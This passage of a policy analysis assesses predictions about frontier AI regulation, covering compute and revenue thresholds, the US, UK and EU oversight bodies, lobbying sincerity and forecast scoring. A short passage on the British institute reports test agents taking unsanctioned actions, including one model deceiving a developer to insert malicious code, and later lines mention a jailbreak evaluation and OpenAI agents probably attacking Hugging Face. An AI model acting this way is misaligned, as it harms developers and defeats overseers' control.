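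A relative threshold would avoid most of this growth. In Epoch AI's central scenario, only about eleven models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the largest training run's compute. The EU's one-third rule for fine-tuning is already relative. However, the law firm Freshfields notes that a company unable to estimate the original model's compute should use a fixed figure, a third of 10^25, for a model with systemic risk. But under a relative threshold, a model could leave the law's scope without becoming any safer, because a competitor had trained a bigger one.

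### The turn to revenue

American legislators spared smaller companies another way, with a $500 million revenue test in SB 53 and Illinois's audit law. New York's legislature originally defined a large developer by how much it spent on training compute, but Governor Hochul negotiated changes that replaced that test with $500 million in revenue. The federal draft of June 2026 used the same figure for its audits. Tech Times lists Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies the draft would cover.

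Cheaper chips don't raise a company's revenue, so under revenue tests, technical progress alone doesn't extend the heaviest duties to more companies. A startup that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has some duties under SB 53, but it doesn't have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk until it becomes a large business.

Revenue is an even worse measure of danger than compute. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A company like that could train a very capable model and stay below any revenue threshold.

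The FRONTIER Act, introduced seven weeks after the federal draft, partly closes this gap. Its revenue threshold for audits is a tenth of the draft's, but it adds the $1 billion spending test, which keeps small developers out. Critics could still point out that revenue thresholds can fall quickly too.

The prediction that agencies would lower thresholds until ordinary developers had to comply has been wrong so far. It has been tested only briefly, because the American order ended early, SB 1047 never took effect, and the newest state laws leave threshold changes to legislators. The best evidence comes from the EU, where the Commission has resisted pressure to raise its threshold and shown no interest in lowering it. Critics were right that coverage would grow without anyone deciding to extend it, but this growth has mostly added models from large developers.

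A threshold can also take on harsher consequences without changing, as when the AI Diffusion Rule reused the 10^26-operation threshold for export licenses. Outsiders can't see whether officials have changed the classified criteria in Trump's June 2026 order, which makes any expansion harder to detect.

### The American and British institutes

The fear of mission creep applied to oversight bodies as well as compute thresholds. The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. Its job was to develop tests and guidance for safe AI, including ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and to give researchers a place to evaluate risks. It could not compel a company to hand over a model. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to their models under voluntary agreements in August 2024.

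Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept its voluntary agreements and its tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems, looking for foreign influence in them, and opposing what the department saw as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

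Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then called for the center to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. That autumn, the center published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Much of the evaluation concerned security. For example, when a common jailbreak was used, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The center also asked the models politically sensitive questions and reported that DeepSeek's repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones.

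The DeepSeek evaluation is a real example for critics who feared that a safety body would end up judging political answers. To score those answers, officials had to decide which statements were inaccurate or misleading, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. The example is limited because the evaluation placed no duty or penalty on DeepSeek, and users who distrusted the findings could ignore them. The institute's staff also didn't seek out the work. An administration opposed to most safety regulation gave the center a new purpose, which supports the critics' broader point that a later government can redirect whatever an earlier one builds.

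The center's compulsory powers have not grown. When the government forced Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, it acted through its export-control bureau rather than the center. Tech Times reported that month that the center still had no formal authorization from Congress and a budget of about $15 million a year. The federal draft would have given it a statutory basis, $100 million a year for three years, authority to certify the auditors of large developers, and direct access to the audit reports. These would be substantial new powers, but Congress has not enacted them.

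Britain's institute has changed less. The government created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, research their safety and share its findings. It said the institute was not a regulator. The institute's early plans covered harms to society as well as weapons and loss of control. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also announced a team to study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

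The institute's new remit covers less about speech, the subject that most worried critics of political control, and more about crime. The institute still relies on companies to give it early access to their models, and Parliament does not appear to have given it power to demand a model or stop a release.

But the institute's testing has become more hazardous. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, describes an August 2026 incident report in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project by deceiving its developer. The institute contained the incident within about an hour. The incident is a reason to supervise the institute's own experiments, which is a different problem from officials gaining power over companies.

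### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024 to prepare for and enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and to encourage the use of AI in Europe. Unlike the American and British institutes, it was always meant to become a regulator. The office gained enforcement powers in August 2026, but these were already in the original Act, so they were not mission creep.

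The Digital Omnibus extended the office's powers. The original Act already let the office supervise an AI system whose maker also built the underlying model. The Omnibus made that authority exclusive for certain systems and added those in the largest platforms and search engines. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares the new powers to those of a competition regulator. The office can carry out inspections, accept binding commitments, and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover, which would be almost €1.4 million a day for a company with €10 billion in annual turnover.

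Some of the office's new powers are less strict than they sound. According to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request for information about the AI systems that the office exclusively supervises, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. The office can also issue a formal decision, which extends the threat of fines to incomplete answers. Part of the change was a transfer of powers from national authorities, so companies' total burden grew less than the office's authority did.

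Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that Hungary has since proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies. She is concerned that the office still has too little influence, because developers partly define for themselves what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. She proposes a public list that would show these choices without dictating them. Like Hungary's proposal, the list would give the office a closer view of how companies work, but it would not put officials inside them.

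The prediction about oversight bodies has proved more accurate than the one about thresholds, though mainly in Europe. Within three years of its creation, the AI Office gained compulsory powers over products it did not originally supervise. The Parliament and the member states approved those powers in the same law that postponed the rules for high-risk AI, whereas in the usual account of mission creep an agency expands its own powers. The American center changed its purpose the most but still can't compel a developer to do anything. The British institute dropped some of the subjects that critics feared it would pursue.

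## Telling sincere fears from lobbying rhetoric

Many people who made predictions about frontier AI laws had money or influence at stake, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make their predictions wrong. Andreessen Horowitz had investments to protect when it correctly forecast how fast the number of very large models would grow, and Huddleston had no obvious financial stake when she mistakenly predicted that the government would keep the powers in Biden's order. A speaker's motive matters most while nobody else can check the claim, for example when only a company knows what a rule would cost it, and stops mattering once events show whether the prediction was true.

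Five questions help in judging whether a speaker means a warning:

1. Does the speaker object when an ally takes the same step?
2. Does the objection shrink when legislators amend the bill to meet it?
3. Is the prediction specific enough to fail?
4. Do the speaker's private lobbying and public statements agree?
5. Did the speaker bear a cost for the prediction, or act on it?

The answers are evidence, but they can't settle whether a fear is sincere, because a shrewd lobbyist can stay consistent for years and an honest person may change position because the facts have changed.

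### When a Republican president took the step

Republicans had led the attack on Biden's order, so Trump's order of June 2026 put critics of the earlier one in an awkward position. Because Biden's order was compulsory and Trump's was voluntary, a critic who had objected to compulsion could fairly treat them differently.

Chilson, who had once advised a Republican acting chair of the FTC, complained in 2024 mainly that Biden was imposing duties without authority from Congress. He was milder about the 2026 order, approving of its statement that it created no licensing requirement and thinking it might improve on the informal arrangements already in place. But he pointed out that it set no firm deadline for deciding whether a model was covered, or for officials' advice on who could receive it next, and he thought officials could use those gaps to pick winners and losers.

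The move from compulsory to voluntary explains much of the change in tone. Still, Chilson had told Congress in 2024 that a president's encouragement of the FTC "will usually drive results". By that reasoning, developers would find a president's invitation hard to decline. Chilson also kept raising practical objections. According to Lawfare, he doubted that the government could review every model, since developers had recently released six in three months. The Lawfare article supported the review but conceded that a voluntary program could become a template for a mandatory one.

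Dean Ball had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House the year before, yet he called the order a mistake that was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". He objected especially to the classified criteria, because most researchers at AI companies have no security clearance and wouldn't know whether the order covered their own models. When the Commerce Department blocked Fable ten days later, he called the directive "simply cartoonish", according to the blogger thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*.

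Thierer, who had warned of "permission slips" in 2023, also criticized the takedown. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he said the administration's priorities seemed to have shifted toward "taking down Anthropic", a company whose policy views he largely opposes. *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* praises him for judging the action on its merits, although its author favors AI safety rules and strongly disagrees with him on AI policy. Some conservative media also objected. The Blaze's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026) called the June order "the regulation that will not say its name".

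David Sacks has the weakest record of the four. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that he dismissed the May draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump then signed a nearly identical order that cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30, and Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases. That answers a complaint about delay, but some critics feared that the order would grow into an "FDA for AI", a regulator that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Sacks replied that the order forbade licensing and that he didn't believe Trump would allow it. His trust in Trump doesn't address what a later president might do, a risk that critics of Biden's order had often raised.

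Sacks later presented the administration's case for forcing Fable off the market. He may have believed that the jailbreak was dangerous, but his objection to government control over releases weakened sharply when his own side exercised that control.

### Objections after an amendment

SB 1047 is a good case for the question about amendments because legislators changed the bill to meet many specific complaints. Ball agreed that it had improved a great deal and limited his objections to the problems he thought remained. Anthropic got many of the changes it had asked for, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

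Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed the August amendments as "window dressing". By then legislators had agreed to remove the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division, both of which the firm had criticized at length in its letter to Wiener two weeks earlier. The amendments left much of the liability in place, so the firm still had a serious objection. But someone who had feared prosecution and an unchecked regulator should have been at least somewhat relieved. Casado's reaction suggests that the firm would have opposed almost any version of the bill, and that those two fears mattered less to it than it had implied in its letter.

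Opponents of preemption can also repeat an old objection after a proposal has changed. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project still complained that the states would get nothing under the Great American AI Act, although that draft, unlike the 2025 moratorium, offered new federal duties. Bullock gave the draft credit for those duties and criticized only how broadly it would override state laws, as we would expect from a sincere critic.

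### OpenAI's path from licensing to licensing's critic

OpenAI has changed position more visibly than any other company. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable systems. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a much weaker measure than licensing, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and added, "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it." In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

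OpenAI then moved back toward regulation. It supported New York's final RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for federal rules, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). On 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules.

OpenAI's own explanation is that frontier safety is a matter for the federal government. Kwon argued in 2024 that the risks concerned national security and that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation. This accounts for OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 and, if "reverse federalism" was a sincere strategy, its later support for similar state laws. But it can't explain why Altman turned against licensing, because the agency he proposed in 2023 was federal.

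A cynical explanation is that OpenAI supports regulation in general but opposes specific bills. That fits its conduct from 2023 to 2025 fairly well but fits 2026 rather badly, since the company backed audits that Illinois will require of it. Alternatively, Altman may have changed his mind as competition with China and American rivals grew. The September call came less than two months after OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The company may have learned from the attack, or it may have wanted to shape rules that it now expected anyway. A national law would also bind its competitors, so OpenAI could want one because it feared an unsafe race or because it feared losing the race.

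The best-known evidence of OpenAI's private lobbying is a paper it gave EU officials in September 2022, while lawmakers were drafting the AI Act. In it, the company argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. Time published the paper in June 2023 and contrasted it with Altman's public calls for regulation. OpenAI said that it had written the paper at policymakers' request. Altman's licensing plan was for systems well beyond GPT-3, so the two positions were compatible. Still, few people who heard him ask for regulation in 2023 would have guessed that his company had also been asking for lighter duties.

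### Andreessen Horowitz and Meta

Andreessen Horowitz describes its political work as a defense of small companies. The firm's *The Precautionary Empire* calls its opponents "baptists and bootleggers," an economists' phrase that refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported those laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more. In the firm's version, sincere advocates of AI safety provide the moral case for rules that protect large incumbents from startups.

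Coalitions of that kind do exist, but the description also fits Andreessen Horowitz. Founders of small startups attract sympathy when they oppose a safety law, and the firm profits if their companies succeed. It has also invested in OpenAI, one of the incumbents that such rules would supposedly protect.

When Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Trump in July 2024, they gave taxes, AI and crypto as their main reasons (Fortune, 2024). Their fear of AI regulation may have been real, but taxes and crypto also gave them reason to prefer Trump, so we can't tell from the endorsement how much AI mattered.

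The founders and their firm have spent heavily since then:

- The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, puts the firm's lobbying expenses for 2023 to 2025 at $6.24 million, on AI, digital assets and other subjects.
- Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reports that the two men gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. It had more than $51 million in hand in April 2026.
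- Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, puts total spending by the firm and its founders in the 2026 midterm elections at $115 million, which presumably includes gifts to Leading the Future.

These sums show that the outcome matters to the firm, but not why. An investor would spend the money whether they sincerely expected regulation to destroy startups or simply wanted higher returns. A campaign's choice of topics is more revealing. Leading the Future's first major target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. An affiliated committee ran advertisements attacking his past work at Palantir, a data company that supplies immigration authorities. The group evidently thought voters would care more about immigration than about the danger it saw in his AI bill.

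Trump's actions in June 2026 gave the founders their clearest chance to show that they opposed government control of AI no matter who exercised it. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* argued that he had imposed a worse version of what they had accused Biden of planning, and sarcastically asked whether they were now admitting their mistake. Techdirt also thought the new federal framework for testing models was worse than Biden's for the "little tech" companies the firm claims to defend, because startups couldn't see how it worked. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) describes the framework as a licensing system and says it was still unpublished in mid-October. Techdirt is hostile to the founders, and they may have objected in private, but a public campaign as loud as the one against SB 1047 would have been hard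 to miss.

The firm has acted on one similar prediction. In July 2025 it announced that it was moving its main company's legal registration from Delaware to Nevada because it distrusted Delaware's courts, and it urged startups to consider doing the same. So its warnings that businesses will leave an unfriendly state aren't empty. But its warnings about California concerned where companies would operate, and moving engineers costs much more than changing a registration.

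Meta has been more consistent. It refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice and withheld some Llama models from European users. Lennett names Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, among those who reportedly pressed Trump overnight to drop the May draft, so Meta opposed oversight before release even under a friendly administration. Techdirt also mentions reports that the administration was furious with Meta for being the only leading American developer that would not let officials vet its models.

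Meta's political spending is also consistent with its public complaints about state rules. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million that year on state elections to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. All this makes it likely that Meta really dislikes outside control over its releases.

### Anthropic and the charge of regulatory capture

Supporters of regulation have also been accused of self-interest. In October 2025 Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and damaging startups. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve an industry or one company in it. A large company can gain from a costly rule if it can afford to comply and its smaller rivals can't.

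Anthropic's political spending and compliance costs seem at first to fit the accusation. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. It had also published a safety framework years before SB 53 required one, so the law cost it less than it cost a company without one.

But SB 53 would be a poor way to hurt startups because, as Amodei pointed out in reply, it spares smaller companies from its main duties. It burdens rivals such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, which can all afford lawyers. Anthropic had also asked California to narrow SB 1047's penalties, which would have made the bill cheaper for every company it covered. A company trying to crush competitors with regulation would have had little reason to do that. It is harder to dismiss the milder charge that Anthropic prefers rules that resemble what it already does and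 would require its rivals to change more.

The Fable directive tested whether Anthropic would accept government power over its own products. According to thezvi, the company complied and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Having asked for regulation didn't take away Anthropic's right to complain, though some commenters thought it did. Someone can want a court to have a power and still object to an official using it by letter on a Friday evening.

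After the shutdown, Anthropic drafted a bill that would let a judge halt a model, so it had not abandoned the principle of oversight. But it had reportedly refused to withdraw Fable when officials first asked, and its bill sets a high bar for stopping a release. This conduct is consistent either with a sincere belief in limited oversight or with wanting credit for supporting oversight while keeping it rare.

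### The advocacy groups and their donors

Nonprofit campaigners can have financial interests too. The clearest case involved Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. In 2024 he also helped found Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety testing, and critics said the bill would create customers for it. He gave up his stake that July and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same. Giving up the stake makes profit a poor explanation for his support, though it doesn't show that the bill was good.

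The donors behind such groups are harder to judge. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded the Center for AI Safety and many similar organizations. Critics of AI safety laws often point out that its main donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. He has reportedly moved the investment into a nonprofit, so he would not gain personally if it grew. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against preemption, received its largest gift in 2021, worth about $665 million at the time, from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The institute therefore doesn't depend on AI companies. But a group that exists to warn about AI still has a reason to keep finding dangers, because that work is what attracted its donors and staff.

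Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, has a more direct connection because he also co-founded the Public First network that received Anthropic's $20 million. That is relevant to his warnings about the FRONTIER Act. But anyone can check his objection about the wait for federal auditors against the bill's dates, and if Congress passes the bill, he could turn out to be wrong. Because his objection is so definite, judging it takes much less trust in the speaker than judging Haworth's complaint that the states would get nothing.

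### Research on influence and on cost forecasts

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences regulation. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems officials discuss, and 13 described direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over the information officials receive. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favored some goals over others.

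The study helps explain why comparing a company's letters with its speeches isn't enough. A company that has persuaded everyone to discuss biological weapons instead of copyright has gained something, even if every statement it makes is true and sincere. But the researchers collected experts' views about channels of influence and did not measure how much any law changed as a result. Their 17 interviews also can't show whether a particular company exaggerated.

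Research on older regulations can help readers assess forecasts of what AI laws will cost. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared forecasts for 28 regulations, mostly American environmental and workplace safety rules, with what later studies found. Counting forecasts within 25 percent as accurate, they found that the forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

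Forecasts of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were much better. For ordinary environmental and workplace rules, they were too low about as often as too high. If a regulator expects 100 factories to spend $1 million each and only 60 comply, the forecast for each factory is right, but the total is $60 million instead of $100 million. The public also gets less protection than the regulator promised, so the researchers suspected that benefits were often overestimated too. For rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, unit costs were consistently lower than forecast, partly because companies found cheaper methods that nobody had expected.

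Something similar may have happened with the EU's training summaries. Some developers hadn't published adequate ones, so even an accurate estimate of the cost per summary would have produced too high a total for the industry.

Most of the forecasts in this research came from government agencies, so it doesn't prove that companies exaggerate, though people often cite it as proof. It shows that early estimates of total cost tend to be too high even when the forecaster has no profit at stake. The research also concerns direct spending on compliance, such as factory equipment, so it offers little guidance on lawsuits, delayed releases and companies leaving California, which worried Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI more.

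### What the tests can settle

The tests work best when the speaker had to choose between a stated principle and an ally or a profit. On that evidence, Thierer and Ball probably meant what they said about government permission, and Chilson probably did too, though he was gentler with Trump. Sacks applied the principle selectively. Casado's response to the amendments shows that the fears his firm had emphasized didn't decide its position on SB 1047.

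The sincerity of OpenAI, Anthropic and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz is harder to judge because each would mostly have acted the same way out of sincere belief or self-interest. More letters and donations won't help tell these motives apart. Better evidence of sincerity would be Anthropic accepting a lawful order to withdraw a profitable model, OpenAI still supporting mandatory rules after the anger over its agents has faded, or Andreessen Horowitz spending against a Republican who favors licensing.

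## Scoring the predictions together

The table below compares twelve of the main predictions with events up to early December 2026. An outcome counts as having come by the predicted route only if the measure the speaker opposed helped cause it. A prediction cannot be tested if its outcome depended on a measure that never took effect. The first nine are from opponents of AI rules, and the last three are from people defending state rules against federal preemption.

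| Date | Speaker | First step | Feared outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | More than 150 executives | EU rules for foundation models | Investors abandon European developers | Has not come |
| February 2024 | Ball | SB 1047 | A ban on new open models | Cannot be tested |
| March 2024 | Huddleston | Executive Order 14110 | Developers need permission (a statute requires a license before release) | Has not come |
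| | | | The same claim (the government can stop a release) | Came by another route |
| March 2024 | Huddleston | Executive Order 14110 | The government keeps its new powers | Has not come |
| June 2024 | Midha | SB 1047 | Most startups leave California | Cannot be tested |
| August 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz | SB 1047 | Covered models at least triple within a year | Partly came |
| December 2024 | House Judiciary Republicans | Federal AI regulation | Officials coerce AI companies over speech | Came by another route |
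| September 2025 | McCune | SB 53 | Fifty sets of state rules | Has not come |
| June 2026 | Ball | Trump's voluntary review order | A licensing regime for models | Partly came |
| May 2025 | Forty attorneys general | Ten-year moratorium | Neither states nor Congress oversee AI | Cannot be tested |
| June 2026 | 203 state legislators | Great American AI Act draft | Industry uses the override to strike down state protections | Cannot be tested |
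| 2026 | Carson | FRONTIER Act | Auditing lapses for a few years | Cannot be tested |

None of the twelve came by the predicted route.

### The licensing claim under two definitions

Huddleston's fear that innovators would need the government's permission has two lines in the table because "permission" has two reasonable meanings, and choosing between them after the event would decide whether she was right. No American law requires a developer to get a license before releasing a model, so she was wrong if "permission" means a license required by statute. If it means that the government can stop a release, her fear came true in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export law to force Fable and Mythos off the market.

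Even "can stop a release" can be read in different ways. After the shutdown, a user of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, asked whether the government would do something similar that year to another model, from Anthropic or another company. Only a binding action would count, such as an export-control directive, a statute or a court-enforced order. The government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 was not binding, so it would not count, even though OpenAI complied.

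The score also depends on how long the power has to last. Commerce lifted its controls in less than three weeks, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the episode as "flip-flopping". Someone who expected a permanent approval system could say this was nothing like it. But Kessler told Congress afterwards that developers now knew what his bureau could do, which suggests the power outlasted the order.

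A prediction's Brier score can depend heavily on how the outcome is defined. The score is the squared gap between the probability someone gave and the result, (p − r)², where r is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose Huddleston had put the chance of her outcome at 0.8. If the outcome is defined as a licensing statute, which did not happen, she scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. If it is defined as a power to stop releases, which did happen, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.

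The 0.8 is an assumption. Huddleston gave no number, and neither did most of the other speakers. People often warn about things they think are fairly unlikely, because a 30 percent chance of a disaster is worth warning about. The assumed probability can matter as much as the definition, as the seven testable predictions from opponents show:

| Assumed probability | Average score, strict reading | Average score, generous reading |
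|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

The strict reading uses the statute definition and counts "partly came" as a failure, so one of the seven outcomes happened. The generous reading uses the wider definition and counts "partly came" as a success, so four did. Both readings ignore how an outcome came about. Giving every prediction a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25. If the opponents meant 0.8, they did worse than that on either reading, but if they meant 0.3, they did better on the strict reading, where most of the outcomes didn't happen.

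### What forecasters expected

Forecasting sites avoid this problem by asking people for a probability and setting a deadline. Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) opened the day after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. In March 2025, the combined estimate from 43 forecasters was a 10 percent chance of such a requirement before 2026. By late November, it was 0.1 percent. Manifold copied the question, and traders there put the chance at 21 percent in June 2025.

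Neither the federal government nor California had introduced such a requirement by the deadline. The March forecast therefore scores 0.01 and Manifold's scores 0.04, compared with 0.64 for a critic who had said 0.8. The forecasters had an advantage, though, because by March 2025 Trump had revoked Biden's order and only ten months remained. Huddleston had spoken a year earlier and set no deadline.

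Forecasts with later deadlines disagreed widely. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* put the chance by 2028 at 49 percent, up from 39 percent in September 2024. But in November 2025, Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025) put the chance before 2028 at only 10 percent. A licensing law would normally give the government a veto, so it makes little sense for licensing to be almost five times as likely as a veto. The Manifold market was small and used play money, so the Metaculus figure, from 72 forecasters, probably deserves more weight. Both forecasts were made before the Fable shutdown.

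After the shutdown, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated a 12 percent chance that another developer would receive a comparable order by the end of 2026, and a 30 percent chance by the end of 2027. It considered the Fable directive an important precedent but thought the reasons for it were largely specific to Anthropic. By early December, no other developer was known to have received such an order.

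Forecasters were calmer than the critics, but they also underestimated the modest measures. At a spring 2023 workshop held by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, professional forecasters and AI experts gave a 15 percent chance that the United States would require reports on large training runs by 2026. Biden's order imposed that requirement within months, which gives the forecast a poor score of 0.72. Only five or six people answered each question, so the forecast is weak evidence of what experts as a whole believed.

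The workshop was better at predicting what might cause stronger action. Its participants gave a 10 percent chance that computing power for training would be limited by 2025, or 30 percent if a "moderate" AI catastrophe came first. No such limits followed, but several of the 2026 bills responded to an alarming event. A forecaster who reasons this way expects strict laws to follow accidents, whether or not a mild law came first.

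Forecasters also expected export controls, which most critics of safety laws overlooked. Around the start of 2025, 74 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software* gave a 75 percent chance of such controls before 2026. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule at about that time, so some of them may have been reacting to the news. Still, they thought export controls on AI software were far more likely than a license requirement for training models, and Commerce used export law against Fable.

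The estimates on open models were too unstable to be much help. Metaculus' *Before 2028, will powerful open-source AI be regulated more tightly than closed-source* had only ten forecasters in October 2024, who gave a 25 percent chance. By August 2025 Metaculus (2025) showed 70 percent, although no new American law had singled out open models in between. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, was also less certain than either side, since its 2024 study didn't rule out future restrictions.

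Supporters of state AI rules can compare their fears with forecasts of federal preemption. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 38 percent in November 2025 and 24 percent by the following March. The market would not count an executive order, but it would count a law that overrode only some state AI rules and replaced them with federal ones. The chance of an override that left AI with almost no oversight was therefore lower than these figures. Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026, with a month left before the market closed.

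History also made a sweeping override unlikely. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress rarely preempts a whole policy area and usually preempts only particular parts of it. Major preemption laws have also tended to be bipartisan. The 2025 moratorium was unusually broad. The narrower bills of 2026 are closer to the historical pattern, so supporters have more reason to take them seriously as possible laws, even though they would displace less state law.

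### Five obstacles to a fair score

A veto or repeal can remove the evidence needed to score a prediction. While SB 1047 was before Newsom, a trader tried to test the claim that it would effectively ban open models, using a Manifold market called *If CA 1047 passes, will we see a cluster of open-source models*. The market was on whether developers would release many open models just under the bill's threshold. Under the market's terms, if Meta had released several models there and none above, that would have counted as evidence of an effective ban. Newsom vetoed the bill, so the threshold never took effect and the claim couldn't be tested this way.

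The market on Newsom's decision also shows why the first step needs its own probability. Nine days before the veto, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 17 percent chance that he would sign the bill and a 6 percent chance that it would become law without his signature. Someone who trusted the market and was certain that the law would end open models should have put the chance of that outcome at 23 percent. Critics usually discussed only what would happen if the bill became law.

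Biden's order left a similar gap. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find, before 2026, that a model had been trained with at least 10^26 operations. Forecasters put the probability at 90 percent, but Metaculus annulled the question and did not score their forecasts. Even if the question had stayed open, the order's revocation would have removed the reporting system most likely to supply the answer.

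A warning that helps prevent what it predicts can look like a bad forecast. The attorneys general warned that the moratorium would leave AI without oversight, and the Senate then removed it from the bill. If they had meant a probability of 0.8, recording the outcome as a failure would give them a Brier score of 0.64 for a warning that may have worked. Recording it as a success would credit them with predicting something that never happened. It is fairer to leave the warning unscored, but doing so also protects people whose warnings were persuasive but wrong.

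It is often unclear whether a warning had any effect. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi doubted Newsom's stated concern about smaller models and argued that he would have been more likely to veto a bill that covered more of them. If thezvi is right, the opponents' campaign may have mattered more than the veto message suggests.

Some outcomes are still unknown years after the prediction. The executives who attacked the EU's plans in June 2023 also predicted disproportionate costs, but the Commission couldn't fine a model developer until August 2026. McCune's prediction about fifty sets of state rules could also prove more accurate in a few years. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, which could make new AI laws easier to pass there.

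One part of a prediction can come true while another is still undecided. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that Trump would issue an order against state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. He signed the order in December 2025, but the second part depends on how quickly lawsuits move through the lower courts. Many slippery-slope claims also have several parts, and people may be tempted to call them correct once the first part happens.

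Later events are easy to mistake for consequences. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centers. Lau and colleagues describe the rule as a response to a loophole in the chip controls, and it came during an uproar over how the administration had policed Nvidia's sales to China. The department could have written the same rule even if Fable had never existed. A critic could still easily present it as the next step after the Fable directive, because the department had cut off foreigners' access to Fable five months earlier and both measures concern what people abroad can use over the internet.

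People also remember vivid predictions better than dull ones. The claim that SB 1047 would send developers to jail spread widely, but it was wrong about the final bill. Sinofsky's remark that presidents reverse their predecessors' orders on the first day received much less attention, although that is what happened to Biden's order. A list of famous predictions therefore tends to include more exaggerations than a random sample.

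The table of twelve has the same weakness. If it included Chilson's warning that officials would make further demands under the Defense Production Act instead of Midha's prediction about startups, it would have one less untestable claim and one more that partly came true. Including LAION's fear that Europe would make open release impossible would add another failed prediction to the opponents' record. A fairer list would start with every prediction made at a set of hearings or in a set of letters, before anyone knew what happened.

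### Totals for each side

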